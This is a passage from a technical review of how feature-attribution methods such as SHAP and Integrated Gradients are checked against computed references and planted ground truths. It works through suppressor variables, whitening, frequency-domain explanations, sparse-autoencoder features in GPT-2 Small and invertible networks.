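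Hwang and colleagues contrast these changes with the Euclidean distances between runs, almost none of which exceeded their threshold. Part of the contrast comes from the thresholds. The distance threshold is lenient because it is the typical distance between two randomly generated explanations, while the threshold for the top three features is so strict that any change in the set exceeds it. On the credit data, the set changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and 19% with 1,600.

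Agreement between repeated runs does not prove that the reference is accurate. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background with k-means clustering, the explanations varied much less from run to run, but on the credit data they were about three to eight times farther from the full-background explanation than those based on randomly drawn rows. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) warns that the shap library may silently replace a large background with 100 random rows, without a fixed seed. Its remedy for the library's linear explainer is to set `max_samples` to the full background size.

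Repeated runs let us separate the tested method's error from the reference's. If the two errors are independent, their mean squares add. For example, if the root-mean-square difference between the method and the reference is 0.5, and the reference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, the method's own error is √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4. Repeating the tested method then lets us split its error into variance, which shrinks as we average more runs, and bias, which does not.

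### Several datasets, and intervals across them

The 500 test inputs in the Latent SHAP experiment came from one simulated dataset and shared one classifier. An interval computed from them would describe how much the score varies between inputs for that classifier, but not the variation between covariance matrices, which could be larger. To measure that, the experimenter has to generate new datasets, fit a new PCA and classifier to each, run both explanations again, and compute the interval from the datasets' mean scores.

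Katakam repeated every task with four random seeds, each with a new dataset and model. The rank correlations of 0.707 and 0.696 on the linear task had standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.041 across seeds. A 95% interval based on four values extends about 1.6 standard deviations to either side of the mean, so the difference of 0.011 is weak evidence of which method is better. On a task with interactions, the new method scored 0.534 and SHAP scored 0.466, with standard deviations of 0.004, so four seeds were enough to distinguish them. When all methods run on the same datasets, an interval for the difference within each dataset is more informative than separate intervals because it removes the variation that affects both methods alike.

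### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. It covers the question being asked, the method and its approximations, and the evidence that the attributions are sound. A report on a PCA test that follows it would state:

- the model, its training data, and whether the explanations concern the probability or the log-odds;
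- the preprocessing, the number of components kept, and any grouping of components;
- the value function, the background points, and whether both explanations used the same ones;
- the number of sets or integration steps, the random seeds, and the spread over repeated runs of the reference and of the tested method;
- the cosine, the relative error, agreement on the top component and on signs, and the error in the sum, with their distributions and the number of near-zero references;
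- the same scores for answers that ignore the model;
- the number of datasets and models, with intervals across them;
- known weaknesses of the setting, such as component scores that are uncorrelated but dependent.

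## Checking against answers known by construction

A high score against Latent SHAP's reference shows that a method agrees with Kernel SHAP, but not that Kernel SHAP is right. To check Kernel SHAP itself, researchers must build the data or the model so that they know beforehand which features matter. If the transform has an exact inverse, they can choose which transformed coordinates matter, and reconstruction error then cannot explain a wrong attribution.

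### A rule planted in the data

Singh and colleagues ran such a test on TRIM, which applies an existing attribution method to the composed model. They drew the input features independently from a standard normal distribution, picked one frequency at random, and labelled each input by whether that frequency's value exceeded its median. They then trained a neural network with three fully connected layers to predict the labels from the raw features. Each attribution method explained the network in terms of frequencies, and passed if it ranked the chosen frequency as most important. They used 500 simulated datasets.

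| Attribution method | Error rate | Datasets out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.4% | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.6% | 18 |
| SHAP | 4.0% | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.2% | 21 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a baseline input. The counts in the last column assume one yes-or-no result per dataset, which is consistent with the margins of error that Singh and colleagues report. Contextual decomposition clearly did better than the rest, but the gap of three datasets between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients could easily be due to chance.

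If a network had learned exactly the planted rule, changing any frequency outside the rule would not change its output, so the exact Shapley values and integrated gradients of those frequencies would be 0. The errors of SHAP and Integrated Gradients must therefore come from numerical approximation or from networks that also used other frequencies.

In the second case, a correct attribution can be scored as an error. Suppose that the label depends only on whether component 1 is above 0, but the classifier has learned the log-odds z₁ + 0.1z₂, where both scores are independent and standard normal. It classifies 96.8% of inputs correctly. For the input (0.1, 2), the correct attributions are 0.1 and 0.2, so component 2 contributes more to this output. The same is true for 6.3% of all inputs, and on each of these, scoring against the planted answer counts the correct ranking as an error. An attribution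 method that missed the classifier's small use of component 2 would get a perfect score.

The low error rate of contextual decomposition is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the method describes the networks more accurately, or that it misses their minor uses of other frequencies.

Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, explain that this kind of simulation assumes a model powerful enough to recover the rule, with enough training data to predict new data almost perfectly. They distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures the model. A planted rule tests descriptive accuracy only if predictive accuracy is almost perfect, and in the example above even 96.8% was not enough.

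The inverse transform allows a more direct check of what the model has learned. The experimenter runs the composed model on splices that keep only the input's score on the planted component. If the output hardly changes across many background points, the model relies on the planted component alone, and the planted answer is also the correct explanation. Otherwise, the experimenter can train the model longer or leave out the inputs whose output changes.

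### A network built by hand

A hand-built model removes the doubt about learning altogether. Kechris and colleagues built one to test Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, their extension of Integrated Gradients to the frequency domain. The inputs are pure oscillations in two classes, one with frequencies around 1 Hz and the other around 4 Hz. The network has two convolutional filters with hand-chosen weights. One passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other only frequencies above it. The rest of the network works like the one-filter network described earlier, so each filter's output is large for one class and almost zero for the other.

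In the frequency domain, the attribution falls entirely on 1 Hz for an input of the first class and on 4 Hz for one of the second. This matches the mechanism, but the test is easy. All other frequencies are absent from both the input and the baseline, so any method that assigns no attribution to unchanged features would pass. A method that ignored the network and picked the input's strongest frequency would also pass.

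The closed-form value ab/π for a single filter is a stricter test because it depends on how strongly the filter amplifies the frequency. Another improvement would be an input with two equally strong oscillations, one at 1 Hz and one at 4 Hz. If the filters were ideal and each oscillation had amplitude 1, the low-frequency filter's output would be 1/π ≈ 0.32, and all of it would come from the 1 Hz oscillation, whereas an answer based only on the input would split the credit equally.

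Hand-built networks can also expose failures. Kechris and colleagues cite an analysis by Adebayo and colleagues of a similar one-layer network, in which Integrated Gradients on image pixels did little more than detect edges. The same attribution method can therefore pass or fail on nearly the same network, depending on the coordinates in which it explains the output.

The PCA test could also use a hand-built model. With eight components, the experimenter could define f(x) = z₁z₃, where z₁ and z₃ are the first and third component scores of x, and give the method under test only f and the forward transform. With the interventional value function, the other six components should then get attributions of exactly 0.

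A planted answer of this kind also doesn't specify how to divide credit between the features that matter. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the output of min(x₁, x₂) differently, but both correctly give 0 to a third feature that the model doesn't use, so the planted answer can't be used to choose between them. Only a computed reference specifies the division, and it does so by adopting one of the two methods.

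### Factors that generate an image

De Mijolla and colleagues tested their method on dSprites, a dataset of small computer-drawn shapes that also appears in later work on Latent SHAP. Five factors generate each image: shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. For the model, they used a rule instead of a trained network. The rule counts the white pixels in the top half of an image and uses the count to assign the image to one of six classes.

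Averaged over the dataset, the attributions went mainly to vertical position and scale, as the rule implies. For one large sprite with no white pixels in the top half, vertical position was the main reason for the lowest class, and scale had a negative attribution.

A smaller version shows where the negative value comes from. Suppose that sprites are equally likely to be in the top or bottom half and equally likely to be small or large. The model outputs 0 for a large sprite in the top half and 1 for any other, so its average output is ¾. For a large sprite in the bottom half:

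- With the position alone known, the output is always 1.
- With the size alone known, the output is 1 half of the time, so v is ½.
- With both known, the output is 1.

The Shapley formula gives position an attribution of ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − ½) = ⅜ and size an attribution of ½(½ − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = −⅛. They sum to ¼, the difference between the output and its average. The attribution to size is negative because a large size makes this class less likely on average, even though it makes no difference to a sprite in the bottom half.

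In the real experiment, the expected answer was less precise. Two shapes of the same scale can have different numbers of white pixels, and rotating a sprite that straddles the middle can move pixels into the top half. Shape and orientation should therefore get small attributions rather than none. De Mijolla and colleagues judged only whether the overall pattern was consistent with the rule.

The experiment also used features that a neural network had learned from the images, with a learned approximate inverse, instead of the five factors themselves. It therefore tested the learned features and the Shapley calculation together. The true factors have an exact inverse, so running the same calculation on them would give a computed reference. The difference between the two explanations would measure the error that the learned features add.

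### Equations in place of a rule

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, took their planted answers from physics. The Lorenz-63 system is a set of three equations from early research on atmospheric convection, and a standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance in new data. The equations also determine how the true future state changes with each variable of the present state. From these derivatives, they built three references without using the network, one for each family of explanation methods.

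| Reference computed from the equations | Methods with the same form |
|---|---|
| Derivative at the current state | Saliency, which is the network's plain gradient |
| Derivative times the current value of each variable | Input×Gradient, LRP |
| Average derivative on the path from a baseline, times the distance travelled | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

Each family agreed best with its own reference. Attribution sizes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, excluding one LRP rule that ignores negative contributions. The correlations fell to 0.19 to 0.33 with another family's reference. Agreement on signs depended much less on the choice of reference, falling from 90–100% with the matching reference to 65–76% with another family's.

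Someone who scored Integrated Gradients against the plain derivatives would therefore report a failure, although the two answer different questions.

The study's other result concerns what the network had learned. In regions of the system where small differences grow much faster in one direction than in others, the forecasts were somewhat worse than in calmer regions, but the explanations agreed better with the equations. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly in the calmer regions, so a network can have many wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well.

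Saliency gives the network's gradient exactly, so any gap between that gradient and the derivative from the equations must come from the network, not the explanation method. A network that explains 99.99% of the variance can still differ from the equations in how it responds to its inputs. High accuracy is therefore weak support for the assumption behind TRIM's simulation. The composed model avoids this problem because its reference comes from the trained model itself, including its mistakes.

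### A feature that helps without predicting

So far a planted rule and the model's behaviour have differed only because the model had learned the rule imperfectly. They can also differ when the model is as good as possible. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a problem with two features and a label y that is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

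x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with mean 0. Feature 2 contains only noise, so nobody can predict the label from it alone. But if the two noises are correlated, a model can use feature 2 to reduce the noise in feature 1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Background pixels in a photograph can be suppressors if the model uses them to estimate the lighting and correct the brightness of the object.

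Suppose that both noises have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The best guess of η₁ from feature 2 is then 0.8x₂, and the best linear classifier subtracts it:

f(x) = x₁ − 0.8x₂

The irrelevant feature, x₂, has −0.8 times the weight of the relevant one, x₁. A classifier using x₁ alone is right 84% of the time. Subtracting 0.8x₂ from x₁ reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.36 and raises the accuracy to 95%. A classifier using x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

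For the input (2, 1) the output is 1.2, and four common ways of measuring importance give different results:

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −0.8 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 2 | −0.8 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.27 | −0.07 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1.36 | 0 |

Only the covariance assigns zero to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues proposed this measure for brain imaging in 2014 and called it the "activation pattern". It describes how each feature varies with the output over the whole dataset, so it does not divide the output for a single input among the features.

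The conditional value is small here only because of the input. At (2, 0), the conditional values are 1.67 and 0.33, although feature 2 is at its mean and its interventional value is 0. A value of 2 for feature 1 could be partly noise. Learning that feature 2 is 0 makes this less likely, which raises the expected output, and feature 2 is credited with part of the increase.

Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for many other methods. Integrated Gradients, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots give the suppressor some importance. The test of deleting features and measuring the loss of accuracy, which many researchers use to decide whether an explanation is correct, also does this. SHAP, LIME and LRP did the same in an earlier experiment with 64 features, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

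Wilming and colleagues also warn that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the relevant feature. That ratio depends on the units. Dividing feature 2, the suppressor, by 4 multiplies its weight by 4, to −3.2, but doesn't change its Shapley value. In any units, the root-mean-square interventional value is 0.8 for feature 2 and 1.41 for feature 1. The suppressor's root-mean-square value is always smaller in this two-feature problem, although its value for a particular input can be larger.

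### Images with planted shapes

*XAI-TRIS* extends the problem to 64 × 64-pixel images. Each image contains a T-shaped or L-shaped block figure, or both, over a noisy background, and only the figures' pixels count as important. In the simplest of the four tasks, the network has to tell a T in one corner from an L in another. In the other three, the figure multiplies the background, the figure moves and rotates, or the class depends on whether the two figures have the same sign.

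Smoothing the background turns some of its pixels into suppressors, because the noise next to a figure is then correlated with the noise underneath it. The classifiers appear to use this correlation. In the simplest task, logistic regression was 89.7% accurate with unsmoothed noise when the figure had a weight of 0.03 in the image. With smoothed noise it was 100% accurate, even though the figure's weight was only 0.02.

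Explanations usually scored worse on the smoothed backgrounds. When the figures moved and rotated, an edge detector that does not use the network scored better than nearly all of the sixteen attribution methods. But the measures count any attribution to a background pixel as an error, even a correct one to a pixel the network uses to cancel noise.

A computed reference could distinguish these two cases. With pixels as the features, no transform is necessary, because Kernel SHAP measures how much the network uses each background pixel, up to sampling error. A method that matches this reference but scores badly on the planted figures has described the network correctly.

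### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors work through correlations between features, so removing the correlations might also remove the suppressors. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested this on XAI-TRIS images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. Whitening is a linear transform that makes features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Dividing each principal component score by its standard deviation is one version. Clark and colleagues chose transforms in which every new feature still corresponds to a pixel, so that they could display the attributions as an image:

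- Sphering does the same as scaled PCA and then rotates the result back towards the original pixels.
- Symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation are close relatives of sphering that start from a different matrix.
- Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels in order and removes from each one whatever the earlier pixels predict.
- Partial regression replaces each pixel with the part that all the other pixels together fail to predict. The results can still be correlated, so it is not strictly a whitening transform.

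They applied sixteen attribution methods to three types of classifier on the four tasks. Every classifier had to reach an accuracy of at least 80%. On average across all methods and tasks, sphering and the two related transforms brought the scores nearly back to the level for unsmoothed backgrounds. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less, and the benefit varied widely between attribution methods.

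Clark and colleagues also worked out the best linear classifier for the two-feature problem after each transform. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of 0, and they note that this no longer holds with more features. Partial regression was also among the weakest transforms on the images.

The two-feature result looks different once we write out the new features. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal noise variances, partial regression gives

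x₁′ = x₁ − 0.8x₂

x₂′ = x₂ − 0.4x₁

The first new feature is already the best classifier, so the second gets a weight of 0. The calculation still uses the suppressor, but the subtraction of 0.8x₂ is now part of the definition of feature 1 rather than the model. The new feature 2 contains −0.4x₁, so it varies with the label and is not pure noise.

After sphering, the second feature has −0.37 times the weight of the first, which Clark and colleagues count as a failure to remove the suppressor. But that second feature also contains some of x₁. For uncorrelated features with equal variances, the best linear classifier in this problem weights each feature in proportion to its covariance with the label, so a feature unrelated to the label gets a weight of 0. The second sphered feature has a nonzero weight because it carries information about the label, and by Wilming and colleagues' criterion it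 is no longer a suppressor.

The order of the features explains the result for Cholesky whitening. Clark and colleagues leave feature 1 unchanged and correct feature 2. The opposite order leaves the suppressor x₂ unchanged and turns feature 1 into x₁ − 0.8x₂, apart from scaling. These two new features are uncorrelated and x₂ is unrelated to the label, so the weight of x₂ is 0. Cholesky whitening can therefore remove a suppressor's weight as well, but only if the analyst already knows which feature is the suppressor and puts it first. On the images, Clark and colleagues tried one order, from top left to bottom right, which they acknowledge was arbitrary.

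Clark and colleagues trained a new classifier for every transform, whereas the PCA test explains one fixed model in new coordinates. A score may therefore improve after whitening because the features are easier to explain or because the new classifier relies on different pixels. They could have trained each classifier once, on the original images, and explained it through the composed model, because all five transforms have an exact inverse as long as no pixel is an exact linear combination of the others. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how much of the improvement came from retraining.

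Linear suppressors mostly disappear in the PCA test. The principal components of the two-feature data are about (0.87, 0.48) and (0.48, −0.87). Both vary with the label, and the best classifier uses both. At the input (2, 1), their attributions are 1.09 and 0.11. Each component mixes the two features, so the planted statement that feature 1 matters and feature 2 does not has no equivalent for components. A Kernel SHAP reference for components therefore avoids the objection about suppressors if the model is the best linear one. But a good score on components is not evidence that Kernel SHAP would meet that objection on the raw features.

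### Explaining the model or the data

Whether −0.8 is the wrong attribution for the suppressor depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Their main argument is that people who are told a feature is important usually assume it is related to the outcome, so a doctor who assumes this about a suppressor will form a false belief about the disease. In *EXACT*, a platform for comparing explanation methods, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) accept that suppressors are useful to a model but consider it misleading to highlight them.

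*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can change the model's output without affecting the real outcome. It also points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove variation related to it from other features. For example, if a blood marker rises with age in healthy people, a model may use age only to correct the marker. An auditor who sees a large attribution for age could conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of disease, when the model uses age to keep the marker's normal rise from being counted as one.

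The opposing view is that an attribution describes the model, and the model in the example does subtract 0.8x₂. If a sensor for feature 2 breaks and reads 5 too high, the output falls by 4. An explanation that gives feature 2 no importance would mislead an engineer looking for the cause.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application, though they discuss interventional and conditional value functions rather than suppressors. Each of their two main experiments favours a different value function. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they set the features with the largest attributions to their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with interventional attributions, because the conditional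 ones gave some of the credit to features that the model barely used.

The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over the whole group. Interventional attributions did about as well after the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression which also spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional attributions took six hours.

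Conditional attributions can also reveal indirect use of a feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index as an input, and conditional attributions still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with the model's inputs. An auditor could use this to look for reliance on a sensitive attribute that the developers left out.

Both value functions give the suppressor credit, so choosing between them to suit the application does not settle the argument about suppressors. For Chen, Janizek and colleagues, being "true to the data" means using the correlations among the features. Wilming and colleagues instead want an association with the label, which neither function measures.

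Their criterion has its own difficulties when features interact. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, so by this criterion neither can be important, even though together they determine it. The XAI-TRIS task with two figures has the same structure, in that no single pixel of a figure reveals the class. The benchmark still counts these pixels as important because together they determine the class by construction.

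The same data could also have a different origin. Suppose that x₁ is a measurement of the label, that a faulty instrument sometimes reverses its sign, and that x₂ records whether it was reversed. The label is again the product of x₁ and x₂, and every combination is as frequent as before, but now x₂ is a nuisance that the model uses to correct x₁. No attribution method can distinguish these two cases using only the model and the data. Calling x₂ a suppressor requires knowing how the data arose, which researchers know in a simulation but often don't in practice.

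Where that knowledge exists, Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest re-expressing the model in terms of the independent factors behind its features, so that the two value functions agree. In the two-feature problem, the coordinates x₁ − 0.8x₂ and x₂ are independent, and the original features can be recovered from them exactly. Kernel SHAP on the composed model then gives attributions of 1.2 and 0 at the input (2, 1). These describe the original model exactly, and the feature unrelated to the label gets zero. However, the reader has to know that the first coordinate is a measurement corrected using feature 2. PCA would not have found these coordinates, because it uses only the variance of the features, not the label.

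## Judging what carries over to real models

An attribution test can use artificial data, an artificial model or an artificial transform, and the PCA simulation for Latent SHAP used all three.

The data and the model can be real. The composed model f(T⁻¹(z)) exists for any trained model f, so Kernel SHAP can compute a reference for a deep image classifier as well as for a logistic regression. Real applications usually lack an invertible map to features that people understand. For example, an exact formula converts a photograph into spatial frequencies and back, but no formula rebuilds a photograph from labels such as "smiling" and "wearing glasses".

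### Exact transforms on trained models

Brenning's land classifier is an early example of an exact transform on a real model. It detects rock glaciers, which are slowly creeping masses of frozen ground with no visible surface ice. The data cover 1,000 locations in the Chilean Andes, half on rock glaciers. Six of the 46 features describe the terrain, and the other 40 measure striped texture in satellite images. The texture features are highly correlated with one another. For the median texture feature, the strongest such correlation is 0.92.

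In one analysis, Brenning applied PCA to the texture features alone and left the terrain features unchanged, so the transform was still exact. The first texture component is roughly an average of all 40 texture features, so a high score means stripes of any kind, and the predicted probability of a rock glacier rises with the score. The second component is high where the stripes form no coherent, repeated pattern, and the model predicts a rock glacier less often in those places. Brenning suggests they may be erosion gullies or jagged slopes.

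This reading makes sense to a geographer, but Brenning did not test it. The slightly lower accuracy of a model retrained on components does not test it either, because that accuracy measures only how well a random forest learns from components. A direct test would be to collect images of gullies and check whether they have high scores on the second component and low predicted probabilities.

De Mijolla and colleagues used the Fourier transform to compare two neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes too slight for people to notice but able to change a classifier's answer. For a photograph of a horse, the ordinary network relied partly on high frequencies, which carry fine detail, while the robust one used only coarse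 structure. A perturbation then changed the ordinary network's answer from "horse" to "ship", and according to the attributions, the mistake came from high frequencies. Averages over the whole dataset showed the same difference.

A separate study by Wang and colleagues hid some frequencies from the network and reached broadly the same conclusion. That supports the general claim about the two kinds of network, but it is weaker support for the individual attributions, because the Shapley calculation also replaces frequencies and both methods could go wrong on the unnatural images that result.

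The method also changed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, de Mijolla and colleagues computed an attribution for each frequency and summed them within bands. On larger photographs from ImageNet, they treated each of 25 bands as a single player. As with grouped components, each procedure needs its own reference.

Vielhaben and colleagues checked their virtual inspection layers, which also use the Fourier transform, more thoroughly. They first trained a network to recognise combinations of four frequencies in artificial signals. The frequencies that determined the label received 94% of the positive attribution with little noise and 80% with strong noise. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and gradient times input all scored the same because the network was almost linear, so the test could not show which would work best on a more complicated model.

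They then explained a classifier of recorded spoken digits. Starting from silence, they added frequencies in order of attribution and measured the average probability of the correct digit. They also tested deleting frequencies, starting with the most important.

| Method | Adding frequencies (higher is better) | Deleting frequencies (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.32 |
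| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Plain gradient | 0.36 | 0.59 |

LRP did better than Integrated Gradients in both of these tests, but it would have scored lower for every difference from a reference computed with Integrated Gradients. Vielhaben and colleagues caution that removing frequencies creates unnatural recordings, which may also change the probability. Neither kind of test establishes which explanation is right.

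For their most convincing check, they planted a shortcut in real data by adding noise only to recordings of the word "zero", then trained a new classifier. It labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero" whatever the digit, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. Its attributions were mostly below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The explanations for the normal classifier and the one trained with the planted noise looked much more alike in the time domain than in the frequency domain.

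They also used this tool on a heartbeat classifier and concluded that it relied on the signal's average level instead of the features a cardiologist would use. The average level had the largest attribution for 44.3% of test samples. The evidence is weaker here because the attributions compare the signal with zero. If all heartbeats had a similar average level well above zero, removing that level could change the output a lot even if it didn't help distinguish one heartbeat from another. Adding a small constant to each signal and running the classifier again would show whether the level matters.

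### Exact transforms inside a network

An exact transform can also go between two layers of a network. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai and colleagues rotate the activations a of an inner layer with an orthogonal matrix and immediately rotate them back, which leaves the output unchanged. If the columns of U span one group of the rotated directions, that group's attribution is

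R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)

The vector c describes how the network responds to each activation. For LRP, its entries are the activations' attributions divided by the activations themselves.

Their first method, principal relevant component analysis, chooses the directions with the largest average attribution. These are the leading eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ]. If c equals a, this matrix is 2E[aaᵀ], and the method reduces to PCA without mean subtraction. Ordinary PCA therefore finds the most relevant directions only if the network responds most strongly to the largest activations.

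This was often a poor assumption for image classifiers. Chormai and colleagues kept a single direction, attributed its contribution to patches of the image, and removed the patches in order of importance. A lower score means the classifier's output fell faster.

| Direction kept | VGG16 with LRP | VGG16 with Shapley values | NFNet with LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 |
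| First relevant direction | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 |
| All directions | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 |

On NFNet, the first PCA direction did worse than a random one, so anyone who runs a PCA test on a real network should either keep every component or group the dropped ones into a residual player.

Removing patches tests whether the highlighted parts of the image affect the output, but not whether the credit is correctly divided among directions. An exact Shapley reference could test that with little compute. The paper's second method splits the activations into four groups of directions, which have only 16 subsets, so with 100 background images the reference would take 1,600 runs of the later layers for each explained image. Comparing the paper's approximate Shapley attributions with this reference would show how accurate they are on a real network.

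### Readable features without an exact inverse

In their second experiment, Bitton and colleagues applied Latent SHAP to CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels each. They trained a neural network to predict the label "attractive" from the pixels, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 78.5%. A second network, which served as the one-way map from pixels to readable features, predicted the other 39 labels, such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup", with an F1 score of 82.7%.

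Bitton and colleagues judged explanations of single photographs by eye and found them more informative than highlighted pixels. For the dataset as a whole, they compared the attributions with each label's correlation with attractiveness. Heavy makeup was positively correlated with attractiveness and mostly had positive attributions where it was present. Being male showed the opposite pattern.

A method that ignored the classifier and reported only the label correlations would pass this comparison perfectly, and a correct explanation would fail it if the classifier had not learned to use makeup. The explanations also depended on the background. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important feature with 50 background photographs but fell out of the top nine with 150.

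De Mijolla and colleagues had studied the same question with an approximate inverse, a network that edits one attribute of a face at a time, which let them check an explanation against the classifier's behaviour. For one man, "young" received a noticeable attribution although editing it hardly changed the picture. They ran the classifier on a series of edited pictures and confirmed that its output did change. This is a better check than label correlations, but any flaw in the editing network affects both the explanation and the check. If making a face "younger" also smooths the background, neither would show whether the classifier responded to the face or the background.

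A third case comes from language models. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activations as a large number of features, most of them zero for any given word, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests SHAP on 32,768 such features in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

The decoder only approximates the original activations, so these features are not a complete transform. They also don't correspond one-to-one with activations. GPT-2 Small represents each token with 768 numbers per layer, so the encoder never produces most combinations of 32,768 feature values. If we change one feature, decode, and encode again, we will generally get different feature values from the ones we specified.

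Adding the reconstruction error as a residual player, as with truncated PCA, would restore the missing information, so a reference could be computed. But many different feature lists would then describe the same activations, and the reference would depend on which list the encoder produced.

The study does not use such a reference. It trains small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a film review is positive, and explains the probes with SHAP. It then intervenes on GPT-2 itself, either by setting a feature to zero (ablation) or by adding a fixed amount to it (steering), and measures the change in how strongly GPT-2 favours "wonderful" over "awful". The baseline for this comparison is activations that the autoencoder has encoded and decoded without any edit, which keeps the autoencoder's own errors out of the result.

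The table gives rank correlations with the effects of steering 116 features through the linear probe's explanation.

| Score for each feature | Agreement on size | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP's poor result on direction is less serious than it looks, because the signs of its average values are close to random here. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's averages over 2,000 evaluation sentences and 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the true difference is about zero and the measured difference is mostly sampling error.

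Attributions for single sentences avoid this problem. Among features active in a sentence, the attributions' average correlation with the effects of ablation was 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction. These correlations are still weak, and approximation error can't explain that, because SHAP values for a linear probe are exact. The probe may use features differently from GPT-2, and SHAP compares each feature with its average, while ablation compares it with zero. A method could therefore match the SHAP reference perfectly here and still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

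The SHAP-like methods also agreed with one another much better than with the interventions. For a nonlinear probe, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies what drives the language model.

### Why failing an easy test is more informative

In the PCA simulation, Latent SHAP had eight continuous features that together contained all the information the classifier used. On CelebA it had 39 yes/no features, which another network predicted with some errors. These features left out everything about a face that the labels don't cover. The classifier was also a deep network instead of a logistic regression. Latent SHAP also learns from raw splices, which for photographs mix the pixels of two faces, and neither network was trained on such images.

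Each of these differences could lower the accuracy of the explanations, and nobody has measured by how much. The difference in dimension alone could be serious, because Latent SHAP estimates missing outputs by averaging over nearby points, and a few hundred background points cover 39 dimensions far more thinly than eight. The simulation's mean cosine of 0.93 shows that Latent SHAP can approximate Kernel SHAP on a nearly linear problem with no missing information, but it is not an estimate of the method's accuracy on faces.

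A very low score would have been more informative. If a method cannot recover the attributions when the features contain everything the model uses, there is little reason to trust it when the features leave something out. The experimenter first has to rule out faults in the test, such as different backgrounds or a mix-up between probability and log-odds. The easy case must also be one the method is meant to handle, because a method designed for yes/no features might fail on continuous component scores and still work on CelebA.

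Even a perfect score can mean little, since the linear regression that solves the simulation exactly would miss every interaction in a deep network.

### An intermediate test with an invertible network

A harder test could keep the exact reference by combining a real trained model with an artificial nonlinear transform that has an exact inverse. Neural networks can be built to have exact inverses. A common building block, the affine coupling layer, splits its input into two parts, u and v. It leaves u unchanged and replaces v with v × exp(s(u)) + t(u), where s and t can be arbitrary neural networks. Because u is unchanged, subtracting t(u) and then dividing by exp(s(u)) recovers v. For example, with s(u) = 0 and t(u) = u², the layer turns (2, 3) into (2, 7), and subtracting 2² from 7 gives back 3.

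Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, used such layers to translate a trained network's inner activations into groups of numbers that stand for recognisable concepts. The layers were trained on pairs of images that share a concept, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours. For each pair, the training objective favours similar numbers for the shared concept and unrelated numbers for everything else. A residual group holds whatever the named concepts do not cover. For a classifier of coloured digits with 64 inner activations, the translation assigned 22 dimensions to the digit, 11 to the colour and 31 to the residual.

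Esser and colleagues wanted to interpret and edit images, but their translation would also suit a reference test:

1. Divide the trained network at an inner layer into an earlier part E and a later part G.
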